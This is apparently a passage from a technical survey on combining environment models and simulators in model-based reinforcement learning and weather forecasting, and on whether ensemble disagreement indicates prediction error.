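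A single network and an ensemble can also be compared at equal memory use. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers, so four networks take up about as much memory as one network twice as wide. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compares one wide network with several thinner ones, and notes that ensemble members can also save memory by sharing some of their parameters. An ensemble is easier to split across processors than a large network because its members can train independently. Abe and colleagues add that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, so an ensemble may be more convenient even when a larger network could do as well.

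*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to imitate an ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model of the same size as one member on a mixture of this text and the original data. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the student 3.36, and the best ordinary model of that size 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the gain with an eighth of the computation per prediction. When the teacher was a single model, the student still improved on it and reached about 3.43, the estimated limit for one model of unlimited size. For an agent that makes millions of imagined predictions, a distilled environment model could need much less computation than an averaged ensemble, but it would reproduce the errors the members share and lose the information in their disagreement.

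Control variates need only one simulator, but the agent must rerun it from every real state and train a classifier to weight the simulated data. Each experiment by Hemo and colleagues took about a day, and they report that a standard graphics processor with 4 gigabytes of memory would be enough. For a physical robot, the real trials would probably be a larger burden than the computation, and extra computation can't replace them when all the models are wrong in the same way.

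## Do models built in different ways correct each other's biases?

Averaging models that have the same design and learn from the same recordings does not remove the systematic error they share. Adding models with different designs or data might cancel that error if they err in the opposite direction, but this has to be tested.

The most direct test of this idea on a robot uses hand-built simulators, not learned models. Weather and climate forecasting provides more evidence because many separately built models, some of them now learned, predict the same atmosphere.

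### A humanoid trained in several simulators

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained controllers for a humanoid robot in up to three physics simulators at once: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. Engineers wrote the equations in these simulators, rather than training a network to learn them from recordings. Each simulator makes its own approximations, for example in how it calculates the forces when a foot hits the ground. Lei and colleagues call these approximations "simulator inductive bias" and argue that a policy trained in one simulator inherits them.

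The usual protection is *domain randomisation*, which varies settings such as friction during training. Lei and colleagues object that this changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves, so the training data stays close to that simulator's version of physics.

They also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators, which picks one at random for each step, is closer to reality than any single simulator. Distance from reality is the smallest average distance that the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones, measured at the state and action where it is largest. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every single simulator, which is most of what it is meant to show.

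That assumption can hold even if no errors cancel. Suppose one simulator is off by 3 cm when a foot lands and 1 cm when it pushes off, and another is off by 1 cm at landing and 3 cm at push-off. An equal mixture is off by 2 cm on average at both points, which is better than either simulator's worst case of 3 cm. But if both simulators are off by 3 cm at landing, in opposite directions, the mixture is still off by 3 cm there. Averaging the two predicted positions would cancel the error, but a mixture uses one prediction or the other each time. The proof therefore supports mixing simulators to limit the worst-case error more than it supports the idea that they correct each other.

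In the actual system, each simulated robot stays in one simulator, much like using one ensemble member for a whole rollout. A router program gives every simulator the same robot description and, as far as possible, the same friction, gravity and controller settings. The remaining differences come mainly from how the simulators calculate motion and contact. One policy learns from all the simulated robots, so it has to work despite every simulator's errors.

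Lei and colleagues trained policies to imitate 14 human-like motions and tested them in simulators the policies hadn't trained in, including a fourth simulator, MuJoCo. They used no domain randomisation in this comparison. A run failed if the robot's average body position was ever more than 0.5 metres from the reference motion. The table gives the success rates, with an asterisk where the test simulator was also used in training.

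| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 100%* | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7%* | 3.6% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100%* | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9%* | 100%* | 56.4% |

The abstract reports an improvement of 52.8% in MuJoCo, which is the difference in percentage points between using all three simulators and using only IsaacSim, the worst single one. The improvement over IsaacGym, the best single one, is 6.4 points. All the success rates are multiples of 1/140, which suggests ten runs of each motion. If so, 6.4 points is nine more successful runs out of 140.

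Training in an extra simulator helped in some tests but not in others. Policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did much better in IsaacGym than policies trained in either alone, but slightly worse in MuJoCo than policies trained only in Genesis. An engineer who didn't know which simulator was closest to the real robot would still have good reason to use all three, since choosing IsaacSim alone would have been a serious mistake.

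Lei and colleagues also compared the method with domain randomisation on one motion. Policies trained with randomised settings in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of runs in MuJoCo. A policy trained in both simulators without randomisation also succeeded in 10%, but adding Genesis as a third training simulator raised this to 100%. One motion is too little evidence to judge how the two methods compare in general.

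Training in several simulators one after another worked much less well. On five motions, it raised success in unseen simulators by only 3.5% in IsaacSim and 4.9% in Genesis compared with training in one simulator, and it lowered success in IsaacGym and MuJoCo. Training in three simulators in turn gave worse results than training in two in some of the simulators used for training, by 10.7% in IsaacGym and 0.6% in Genesis. Lei and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Training in all the simulators at once avoids the problem but is about as slow as training in the slowest one. An iteration took 5.0 seconds with all three, compared with 4.7 for Genesis and 2.1 for IsaacGym.

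Lei and colleagues then ran policies on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, without further training. They report that every combination of simulators they tried worked. However, these policies had also trained with domain randomisation, and the paper gives neither success rates nor a comparison with policies from a single simulator. The test therefore shows that the method can work on hardware, but not that it needs more than one simulator. It also provides little evidence about learned environment models, whose errors depend heavily on the recordings used to train them. If two networks of different design were both trained only on trotting, their predictions about galloping could differ less than those of two simulators built from hand-written laws of motion.

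### How a combination can beat its best member

Averaging models' predictions guarantees a smaller squared error than the members have on average, but not a smaller error than the best member has. Yet in seasonal weather forecasting, combinations often beat even their best member. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) set out to explain why in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*

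Forecasters usually run each weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of these runs is meant to show how uncertain the forecast is. A multi-model forecast pools the runs of several models, and forecasters score it on the probabilities it gives as well as on its mean. In the version of the toy model that Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, described at a 2011 workshop,

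outcome = signal + chance,

run = signal + model error + variation between runs.

The signal is the predictable part, such as the effect of an unusually warm ocean on the season's temperature. The model error is the same in all runs of one model for a given forecast. A model is *overconfident* if the model error shifts the centre of its runs and the runs vary less than the real outcome does.

Suppose that chance has a variance of 1, and that the model error and the variation between runs each have a variance of 0.5. A single model's mean forecast then has an expected squared error of 1.5, but its runs have a variance of only 0.5. If M such models have independent errors, their pooled forecast has

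expected squared error = 1 + 0.5/M,

variance of the runs = 1 − 0.5/M.

With five models, these are 1.1 and 0.9. The centre of the forecast moves towards the signal as the errors cancel, and the spread widens because the models' centres differ. Both changes make the stated uncertainty more accurate. If each model already had no model error and the right spread, pooling them would not change the distribution. Weigel and colleagues therefore concluded that a combination can beat its best member only if the single models are overconfident.

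The same example shows how a poor model can help. Suppose a second model has a model error with variance 0.8 and a variation between runs of only 0.2, so it is less accurate and more overconfident than the first. Pooling the two lowers the expected squared error from 1.5 for the better model alone to 1.325, and raises the variance from 0.5 to 0.675. This works because the second model still contains the whole signal and its error is independent. But a seasonal model that can't reproduce El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, misses part of the signal, and Weigel notes that adding it to models that do reproduce El Niño would reduce skill.

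Weigel and colleagues checked these conclusions from the toy model against DEMETER, a European collection of real seasonal forecasts from several models. They report that the conclusions also held for near-surface temperature.

Models do not always have to be overconfident for their combination to outperform the best one. Weigel and Bowler (2009), in *Comment on ‘Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill’*, built two improved toy models. In one, combining forecasts that are already reliable can improve on the best of them, and they argue that this toy model may suit forecasts over days. In the other, no such gain is possible, and it may be more appropriate for forecasts over whole seasons.

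Combining reliable forecasts can improve accuracy if each contains only part of the available information. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated influences, each with a variance of 1, plus chance. If each of two models correctly predicts a different influence, either model alone has an expected squared error of 1 on top of chance, while their average has 0.5. A simulator that accurately represents a robot's weight and a network that has learned the friction in its joints could complement each other in this way.

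Weighting the models unequally can improve a combination further if there is enough data to estimate the weights. In an example with two DEMETER models, equal weights gave clearly better temperature forecasts than either model alone, and weights estimated from 40 years of past forecasts did better still. But Weigel reports that weights estimated from fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights. An agent with little real experience faces the same risk, especially if it uses different weights for different states.

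### Correcting one model instead of combining several

If combining models helps mainly by making forecasts less overconfident, a method that needs less computation might do the same. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2009), in *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts*, compared multi-model combination with *recalibration*, which uses past forecasts to find one factor that rescales the mean forecast and another that rescales the spread of the runs. For an overconfident model, the first factor is usually below 1, which pulls the forecast towards the long-term average.

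Shrinking the forecast reduces the model error but also removes some of the signal. In the toy example, if the signal has a variance of 1, the mean forecast has a variance of 1.5, and the best factor to multiply it by is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The table shows the resulting errors, each of which includes 1.00 from chance alone.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.50 |
| One model, recalibrated | 1.33 |
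| Three models with independent errors | 1.17 |
| Three models with an error correlation of 0.5 | 1.33 |
| The same three correlated models, combined and then recalibrated | 1.25 |

If the models' errors are independent, combining the models is clearly better than recalibrating one, because it reduces the errors and keeps the whole signal. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three combined models are only as good as one recalibrated model.

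Weigel and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in temperature and rainfall forecasts from three DEMETER models. A recalibrated single model could on average match the combined models, depending on how skill was measured, and neither approach was better in general, though they preferred combination in principle. The best forecasts seemed to come from combining the models and then recalibrating the result, while recalibrating the models before combining them added little.

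Comparing several environment models with one raw model may therefore overstate the benefit of combining them. A fairer comparison would first recalibrate the single model on some held-out transitions. Like stacking weights, though, the recalibration factors may not hold outside the data they were fitted to.

### Combining learned weather models

Learned weather models work much like an agent's environment model without the actions, and they make longer forecasts by rolling forward in steps of a few hours. Most earlier combinations of these models used one type of design, often the same network trained from different random starts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes FGN, a system that also uses separately trained models.

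Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues (2025), in *MoWE*, combined three models with different designs and training methods: Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet 3. Each model makes its own forecast up to two days ahead. A fourth network, the gating network, then compares the forecasts and computes

combined forecast = W₁ × forecast 1 + W₂ × forecast 2 + W₃ × forecast 3 + b.

The weights are positive, add up to one, and can differ for every place, variable and forecast time. The correction b also varies and can remove errors that all three models share.

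For forecasts 48 hours ahead, the combination had a root mean squared error up to 10% lower than the best single model's. It also beat the plain average of the three forecasts for every variable and forecast time tested. The plain average was less accurate than the best single model at shorter forecast times and became more accurate only at 24 to 48 hours. Aurora was the most accurate model at six hours, and the gating network gave it a large weight. At 24 and 48 hours, the network spread the weights more evenly.

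The result shows that three strong learned models contain complementary information, but not how much of the gain comes from opposing biases. The correction b could have improved a single model too, and Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test the gating network with only one model. FourCastNet 3 produces randomly varying forecasts, and the team used just one of these each time, so averaging removes some of that random variation. They tested on weather from 2015, a year included in all three models' training data. For new weather, the models' errors may be larger and the best weights may be different.

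Learned models can also complement physics-based ones. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) combines AIFS-CRPS, a learned model, with MOGREPS-UK, the British Met Office's detailed physics-based system. The combination improved forecasts of temperature and wind speed at sites across the United Kingdom, especially where the two systems erred in different ways. Calibrating the forecasts both before and after combining them improved accuracy further.

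Averaging can also work well when the models share the same design. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues, 2026) used networks with random internal connections, in which training adjusts only the output weights, to predict a simple chaotic system called the Hénon map. The networks had the same settings and training data and differed only in their random connections.

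Among 100 networks, the errors nevertheless differed by a factor of almost 100, and some networks did well in parts of the system where others did badly. Over several steps, the errors lined up along the direction in which the system stretches small differences, and they fell on both sides of the true value. The average forecast was therefore more accurate than most of the individual ones, and giving more weight to networks that had done well in tests improved it further.

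The average's error grew at about the same rate as a single network's, but from a lower starting point. It also didn't shrink with the square root of the number of networks, as it would if the errors were independent and averaged zero. Estevez Moya and colleagues attribute this to a few networks with very large errors. The paper calls its models a multi-model combination, but they count as an ensemble. An average that beats its members is therefore not proof that differences in design corrected a bias, because random differences between copies can also make the average more accurate.

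### How many independent models are there?

The *effective number* of models in a collection is the number of independent, unbiased models of the same individual accuracy whose average would be equally accurate. If M members have no bias, equally large errors and a correlation of r between any two, the effective number is

1 / (r + (1 − r)/M).

A correlation coefficient can miss a shared bias, because it measures how errors vary around their own averages. Suppose two models both overestimate a robot's speed by 0.3 on average, and their errors vary independently around that with a variance of 0.04. The correlation is zero, so the formula would give an effective number of two. But each model's expected squared error is 0.13 and that of their average is 0.11. A safer measure is

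(members' average squared error) / (squared error of their mean),

which gives 0.13/0.11, or about 1.2.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, provide the data to calculate this for ten learned weather models, including the three in MoWE. They ran all ten from the same 30 starting dates, spread over the four seasons, and examined forecasts of large-scale air flow about five kilometres up. Their *error consensus ratio* is the squared error of the ten models' mean forecast divided by the sum of that error and the models' spread around the mean. By the ambiguity decomposition, this sum equals the models' average squared error, so the effective number is one divided by the ratio.

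| Days ahead | Error consensus ratio | Effective number out of 10 | Reduction in root mean squared error compared with a typical member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 15 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 23% |

The ten models include several very different kinds of network, but averaging them reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent models would. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.51 for forecasts one day ahead and about 0.60 for forecasts a week ahead.

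Garg and colleagues see this as evidence that the shared error comes from the atmosphere's unpredictability, not from the networks' designs. That is plausible for much of the error, since some changes can't be predicted from the starting state. But the ratio also includes any bias the models learned from similar historical data, and it doesn't show how much of the error comes from each source. The difference matters because a better model could remove a shared bias but not unpredictable error.

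Extreme weather is a clearer example of shared bias. Garg and colleagues argue that learned models systematically underestimate events beyond the historical record, and that the error grows the further an event exceeds that record. They report this pattern during recent heatwaves and cold spells, although the errors differed between hot and cold extremes. If every model underestimates a heatwave, their average will underestimate it too.

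They also argue that at present the training data and loss affect forecasts more than the type of network. They cite a study that improved the effective resolution of the weather model GraphCast from 1,250 to 160 kilometres by changing only its loss function. If environment models behave similarly, training the combined models on different data or with different losses may make their errors more independent than using different types of network would.

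Hand-built models also share errors when their builders reuse each other's work. Many climate models share code, numerical methods and data, just as some ensemble members share part of a network. Weigel describes an analysis by Masson and Knutti, who grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institute, or with versions of the same atmospheric component, mostly ended up in the same group. Weighting every model equally therefore gives more influence to designs that exist in several versions.

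It is hard to find weights for climate models that work better than equal ones. How well a model reproduces today's climate is only weakly related to what it projects for the future, and a process that is minor now could become important in a warmer world. Weigel therefore considers equal weights the safer choice in many cases, since poor weights may reduce accuracy more than good ones would improve it.

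Studies of language models offer further evidence, though only by analogy, because they don't test the models as environment models. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models from ten families the same 15 fictional psychotherapy cases and asked each model for written interpretations. They chose this task because a case can have several defensible interpretations. They converted 7,082 answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar the vectors were.

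Their measure, the *Vendi Score*, is also an effective number, but of distinct answers. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities, scaled to add up to one, the score is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

The measure of variety is 1 if all the answers are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. The average was 1.69, and no run exceeded 1.91. Running a single model repeatedly on the same case gave 1.43, so using 16 different models added little to the variety that one model produced by chance. The models differed consistently in how far their answers were from the rest, but which model stood out most depended on which others were in the group.

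The score of 1.69 isn't comparable with the effective number of about two for weather models. If every pair of the 16 answers had a similarity of 0.9, the Vendi Score would be about 1.75, while the formula for correlated errors would give an effective number of only 1.1. More importantly, similar answers aren't necessarily wrong, and the task had no single correct answer to measure errors against. All the models also had to follow the same format and choose from the same ten schools of therapy, which probably made their answers more alike.

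Errors are easier to compare when questions have correct answers. Vega-Barbas and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and one by Goel and colleagues. Both found that more accurate language models tend to make more strongly correlated errors, even when the models have different architectures and come from different companies. If environment models follow the same pattern, making each model in a combination more accurate could leave fewer errors that the others can correct.

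## Does disagreement between models show where they are wrong?

An agent can calculate how much its models disagree about an action without taking it, so many designers use that disagreement to estimate the models' error. In recent tests, disagreement often put predictions in roughly the right order of reliability, at least near the training data. But it was a poor guide to the size of the errors, and in long rollouts of some latent models it fell while the error grew.

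### Ways to measure disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions. For the three members that predict speeds of 1.3, 1.2 and 0.8, it is 0.22. When the state contains many numbers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity.

A more cautious measure is the largest difference between any two members' predictions, which is 0.5 in the example, because a single outlying member is enough to raise it. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this measure to games with several players by adding up the differences in predicted reward over all the players for each pair of members, then taking the largest total. Adding a member can never lower the largest difference,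 so a warning threshold chosen for five members may be too strict for twenty. Adding a member can lower the standard deviation, however. In the example, a fourth prediction of 1.1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.19 but leaves the largest difference at 0.5.

Neither measure takes account of the variances that probabilistic members predict. A *divergence* compares whole distributions. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, use the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' distributions lie from their rescaled geometric mean. For two bell curves with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, it equals

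d² / (8σ²).

If two members predict speeds of 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence is 2 when both predict a variance of 0.01, and 0.02 when both predict a variance of 1. The standard deviation of the means is 0.2 in both cases. A divergence gives little weight to a difference that is small compared with the predicted randomness. It also detects a difference between members that predict the same mean with different variances. However, its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the predicted variances.

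### Ranking errors and stating their size

Disagreement between models could be used to rank predictions by how wrong they are or to estimate the size of each error. Suppose an ensemble makes four predictions with spreads of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and their errors turn out to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The spreads rank the predictions almost correctly, with only the middle two swapped, but they are much smaller than the errors.

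*Spearman's rank correlation* tests the ranking. It replaces each number by its position in the order and calculates the correlation between the positions. With n predictions and no ties, this is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the example, two neighbouring predictions have swapped places, so the sum is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.8.

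*Coverage* tests whether the spreads are the right size. One-sigma coverage is the share of errors no larger than the stated standard deviation, and two-sigma coverage is the share no larger than twice the stated standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve of the stated width, these shares are 68% and 95%. In the example, one-sigma coverage is zero because every error is more than six times its spread. Multiplying all the spreads by ten raises one-sigma coverage to 75% but leaves the rank correlation at 0.8.

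Disagreement between models only has to rank rollouts well if an agent uses it to choose the most reliable one, but its size must also match the size of the error if the agent uses it to set a safety margin of two standard deviations.

Averaging gives no reason to expect the spread of the members' predictions to match the error of their mean. If five members have no bias and independent errors with variance s², their mean has an expected squared error of s²/5, while their expected squared spread is 4s²/5, four times as large. But for the five members that all overestimate the robot's speed by 0.3, the expected squared error was 0.114 and the squared spread only 0.016. Shared error makes the spread too small, and so does randomness in the outcome, because the spread of the members' predicted means doesn't include it.

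### A test on a four-legged robot

The Robotic World Model (RWM) of Li, Krause and Hutter predicts the movements of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its follow-up, RWM-U, uses an ensemble of five predictors and lowers the imagined reward where they disagree. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether this disagreement matches the model's real errors. Singh ran the published RWM-U model on ten 20-second recordings, divided into 20 separate stretches of 400 steps, and trained new versions to test on recordings they hadn't learned from.

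Disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, the length of the rollouts that RWM-U uses to train policies. It also did clearly better than a step counter at every rollout length from 8 steps upwards, so the correlation is not simply due to both disagreement and error growing along a rollout. The newly trained models gave the same result on unseen recordings.

Singh also compared how well disagreement and the size of the model's predicted movement at each step track the error. Predicted movement requires no ensemble. On 70 shorter stretches, the ordinary correlation with the error was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for predicted movement. Over whole stretches, disagreement had a clearly higher rank correlation with the error, but the difference in ordinary correlation was too small to be conclusive.

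Much of the correlation came from differences between difficult and easy rollouts. Over the longest rollouts, of 368 steps, the ordinary correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.42 once Singh removed the average differences between rollouts and between steps. Over 8 or 32 steps, the remaining correlation may have been zero. Disagreement was therefore a better sign of which rollouts went wrong than of when they did.

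The spreads were much too small. At 100 steps, one-sigma coverage was 4.6% instead of 68%, and two-sigma coverage was about 9% instead of 95%. The spreads would have had to be 31 times as large for one-sigma coverage to reach 68%.

### Why the spread was too small

Coverage was only 16% even when the published model predicted a single step from the true state, before any error could compound. The squared error was 174 times what the spread implied, and the shortfall was fairly even across the 45 predicted quantities. Singh notes that disagreement can at most estimate uncertainty about a network's parameters, not error caused by its design.

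The design of the ensemble makes its members even more alike. The five predictors share one large recurrent network, the "trunk", and each has only a small final part, the "head", of its own. Each member has 89% of its parameters in common with all the others. Information missing from the trunk is missing from all five predictions, so the heads can't disagree about it.

During rollouts, the code feeds the members' mean prediction back to all of them at each step. Their spread therefore measures only their disagreement about the latest step and leaves out the error that has built up, as in the earlier example of step-wise averaging.

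Singh changed the last two of these features by training five fully independent models and letting each one continue from its own predictions. The table gives one-sigma coverage at 100 steps, where the target is 68%.

| Ensemble of five | Mean fed back | Separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, shared trunk | 4.6% | 33% |
| New models, shared trunk | 8.2% | 46% |
| New models, fully independent | 15.3% | 60% |

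Both changes helped, and separate rollouts helped more. The 60% is encouraging but uncertain, because the new models in this table were tested on only four stretches from two recordings. In a larger test that held out each of the ten recordings once, separate rollouts gave 42% with a shared trunk and 48% with three independent members.

Greater disagreement explains only part of the benefit of independence. The independent models had 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared-trunk ensemble and predicted better. With the mean fed back, about 70% of the improvement in the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps came from a larger spread and the rest from smaller errors. When Singh shrank the independent models to match the shared-trunk ensemble's total size, the ratio still improved, but the test was too small to confirm such a slight improvement.

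### Correcting the spread afterwards

Even if the ranking is right and only the size is wrong, multiplying the spread by a single correction factor may not be enough. The published model needed a factor of 6.6 after one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. A single factor that gave about the right coverage after one step gave only 27% over 100. This also matters when an agent subtracts disagreement from the reward, because the weight of that penalty can make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows.

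Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each rollout length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. One-sigma coverage was close to 68% at all six lengths. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps reached only 84%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

These results may be too favourable, since the published model could have trained on the same recordings. Singh repeated the procedure with new models and recordings that had not been used to train them. Coverage at 100 steps averaged 67% across all tests, but individual results varied widely. The factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks, and factors fitted to one model failed on another. An engineer would have to refit them for each new model and could trust them only in situations like those used to fit them.

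### A predicted variance that shrinks to zero

Each RWM-U member also predicts a variance, which its designers intended to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Singh found that its standard deviation was about 1,800 times smaller than the error after one step, and traced this to the training loss. The code draws a random prediction from the member's bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value y. On average, this loss is

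(μ − y)² + σ².

The loss is lowest when σ is zero, whatever the true amount of randomness. Singh confirmed this on artificial data with known noise. With the sampled loss, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small. With the usual negative log-likelihood, which penalises a variance that is too small, it was within about 2% of the true level, but it only partly followed changes in the noise.

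RWM-U doesn't use this variance in its penalty, so the fault doesn't affect the disagreement results. It would affect a measure based on divergence, because dividing by a variance near zero greatly inflates trivial differences between members. The fault is probably uncommon. Singh inspected ten public programs with the same kind of variance output, and only one offered the option of training it with the sampled loss.

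Singh's results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the new models learned from 0.13% as much data as the original method used. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect of the wrong scale on an agent is unknown. When RWM-U generates experience for policy training, it feeds back one member's prediction for each simulated robot instead of the mean, and Singh did not test rollouts of that kind.

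### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

In Singh's tests, disagreement grew too slowly as errors built up, and in a latent model it can even fall. Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer's latent model, which works from camera images, five times on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move.

To measure disagreement, they added five small networks that each predict the next code from the current code and action. These networks learn from the codes that the model produces for real images. The single latent model generates the rollouts without using these networks.

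For each trained model, Berger and colleagues chose ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement. The model predicted 50 steps from each state while the trained policy chose the actions. A decoder turned the predicted codes into body positions, and a simulator ran the same actions to show where the body would really have gone.

From familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing. An agent that relied on disagreement would have trusted the later part of these rollouts most, where the error was largest. Both versions of the model tested gave similar results, one with continuous codes and one with the discrete codes that later versions of Dreamer use.

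Some of the measured error may come from the decoder, which doesn't translate codes into positions perfectly. But decoder error can't easily explain the growth in measured error, because the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starting states when the model received a new camera image at every step.

Berger and colleagues propose that rollouts drift towards the codes that were most common in training. Suppose the running robot trips, and the model was trained on thousands of normal strides but few falls. It may predict that the robot stumbles and then runs normally again. All five networks have learned what follows a normal stride, so they agree, even though the real robot is lying on the floor. Disagreement shows how well the networks can predict the next code from the current one, but not whether the current code still describes the real robot.

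The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that disagreement fails to show where the models are wrong. When Berger and colleagues reduced the codes to two dimensions and plotted the rollouts, those from unfamiliar states joined the most common patterns of movement. An ensemble that predicted the robot's physical state directly became unstable instead, with large errors and high disagreement. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

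The model also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, in rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image at every step. This fits a drift towards familiar states, because a trained agent's most familiar states tend to be those in which it is doing well. But the policy had also learned inside the model, so model exploitation could explain part of the overestimate.

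Separate rollouts might not solve the problem, because several latent models trained on the same successful runs could all drift towards the same behaviour and continue to agree. Berger and colleagues didn't test this, but they suspect that the design of such models causes the drift and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't remove it.

### Disagreement away from the training data

Whether disagreement indicates error can also depend on the actions an agent considers. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examined five networks that predict how the image features of a simulated cheetah will change. The networks share a fixed image encoder but started from different random weights. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 for actions similar to those of a policy trained on the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, for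 random actions.

The second figure compares predictions for random actions only with one another, so disagreement might still be higher for random actions as a group than for familiar ones. If so, an agent could use disagreement to detect that it was considering unfamiliar actions, but not to identify which of them had the worst predictions. That is a serious limitation for a planner, which has to compare many untried actions.

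Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the actions separately, in a grid of 16 combinations. The ranking got worse as either became less like the training data. The networks' predicted outcomes were closer to each other and to the training data than the real outcomes were, which resembles the drift Berger and colleagues describe. However, the results didn't meet the standard Vakalis had set in advance for calling it an attractor.

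One remedy is to add a second warning based on distance from the training data. Vakalis weighted this distance and disagreement equally, which slightly improved the ranking for the original five networks. Vakalis then applied the same rule to two other types of latent model.

| Model type | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Equal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
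| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The figures are rank correlations with the error. The combination was slightly worse than disagreement alone for both types, so a correction tuned on one kind of model may not suit another. Disagreement remained useful, although much less so for LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards. The tests covered only one way to combine the two signals, so a different rule might work better. They also didn't measure whether a better ranking would lead to better actions.

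### One member or the combination?

How an agent should interpret disagreement depends partly on whether it will use one member's prediction or combine all the members' predictions. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show this in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* with an unusual score. They draw an outcome from the model's own prediction and calculate how far the true probability lies from that outcome. A model scores badly if it often predicts outcomes that are unlikely in reality.

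For an event such as a slip, let p be the probability that a member predicts. With squared error, the expected score of a randomly chosen member is

(average p − true probability)² + variance of p + average of p(1 − p).

The three parts are the bias of the average prediction, the disagreement, and the randomness that the members predict. Suppose the true probability of a slip is 0.9. The table compares two pairs of members that both predict 0.5 on average.

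| Members' predictions | Bias | Disagreement | Predicted randomness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

If the agent will use only one member, as MBPO does at each imagined step, the 0.09 is epistemic uncertainty about which member is the better choice. If the agent uses the average probability of 0.5, it no longer has to choose, and the 0.09 becomes part of the randomness in the combined prediction, which is 0.25 for both pairs. An agent that keeps only the average can't distinguish an event to which all its models assign a probability of 0.5 from one on which they disagree. It has to keep the separate predictions to use disagreement as a warning.

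Disagreement can also be a benefit when the members' accuracy is held fixed. When Alamri and colleagues compare the combination with its members, disagreement appears with a minus sign, as diversity does in the formula of Wood and colleagues. Disagreement can still serve as a warning, because the members' accuracy differs from one action to another. In Singh's tests, when the predictions were more spread out, their average also had a larger error.

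The agent cannot detect the bias of 0.16 from either use of the members' predictions. To find it, the agent would have to learn how often the robot actually slips.

### What agreement justifies

Strong disagreement between models proves that at least some of them are wrong, as the ambiguity decomposition shows. Agreement suggests only that another model with the same design and data would probably make a similar prediction.

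Agreement between models can be misleading when they share the same error. Vakalis applied the same sets of actions to the simulated cheetah and to each of five networks, and compared the effects on the speed of the cheetah's torso after five steps. All five networks had learned to represent the current speed, but they predicted that the actions would change it much less than the actions really did. Their predictions explained at most 6% of the variation in the real effects, while the same method explained about 39% when Vakalis applied it to the real final states. Because all five networks predict almost no effect, they will agree closely even about an action that has a large one.

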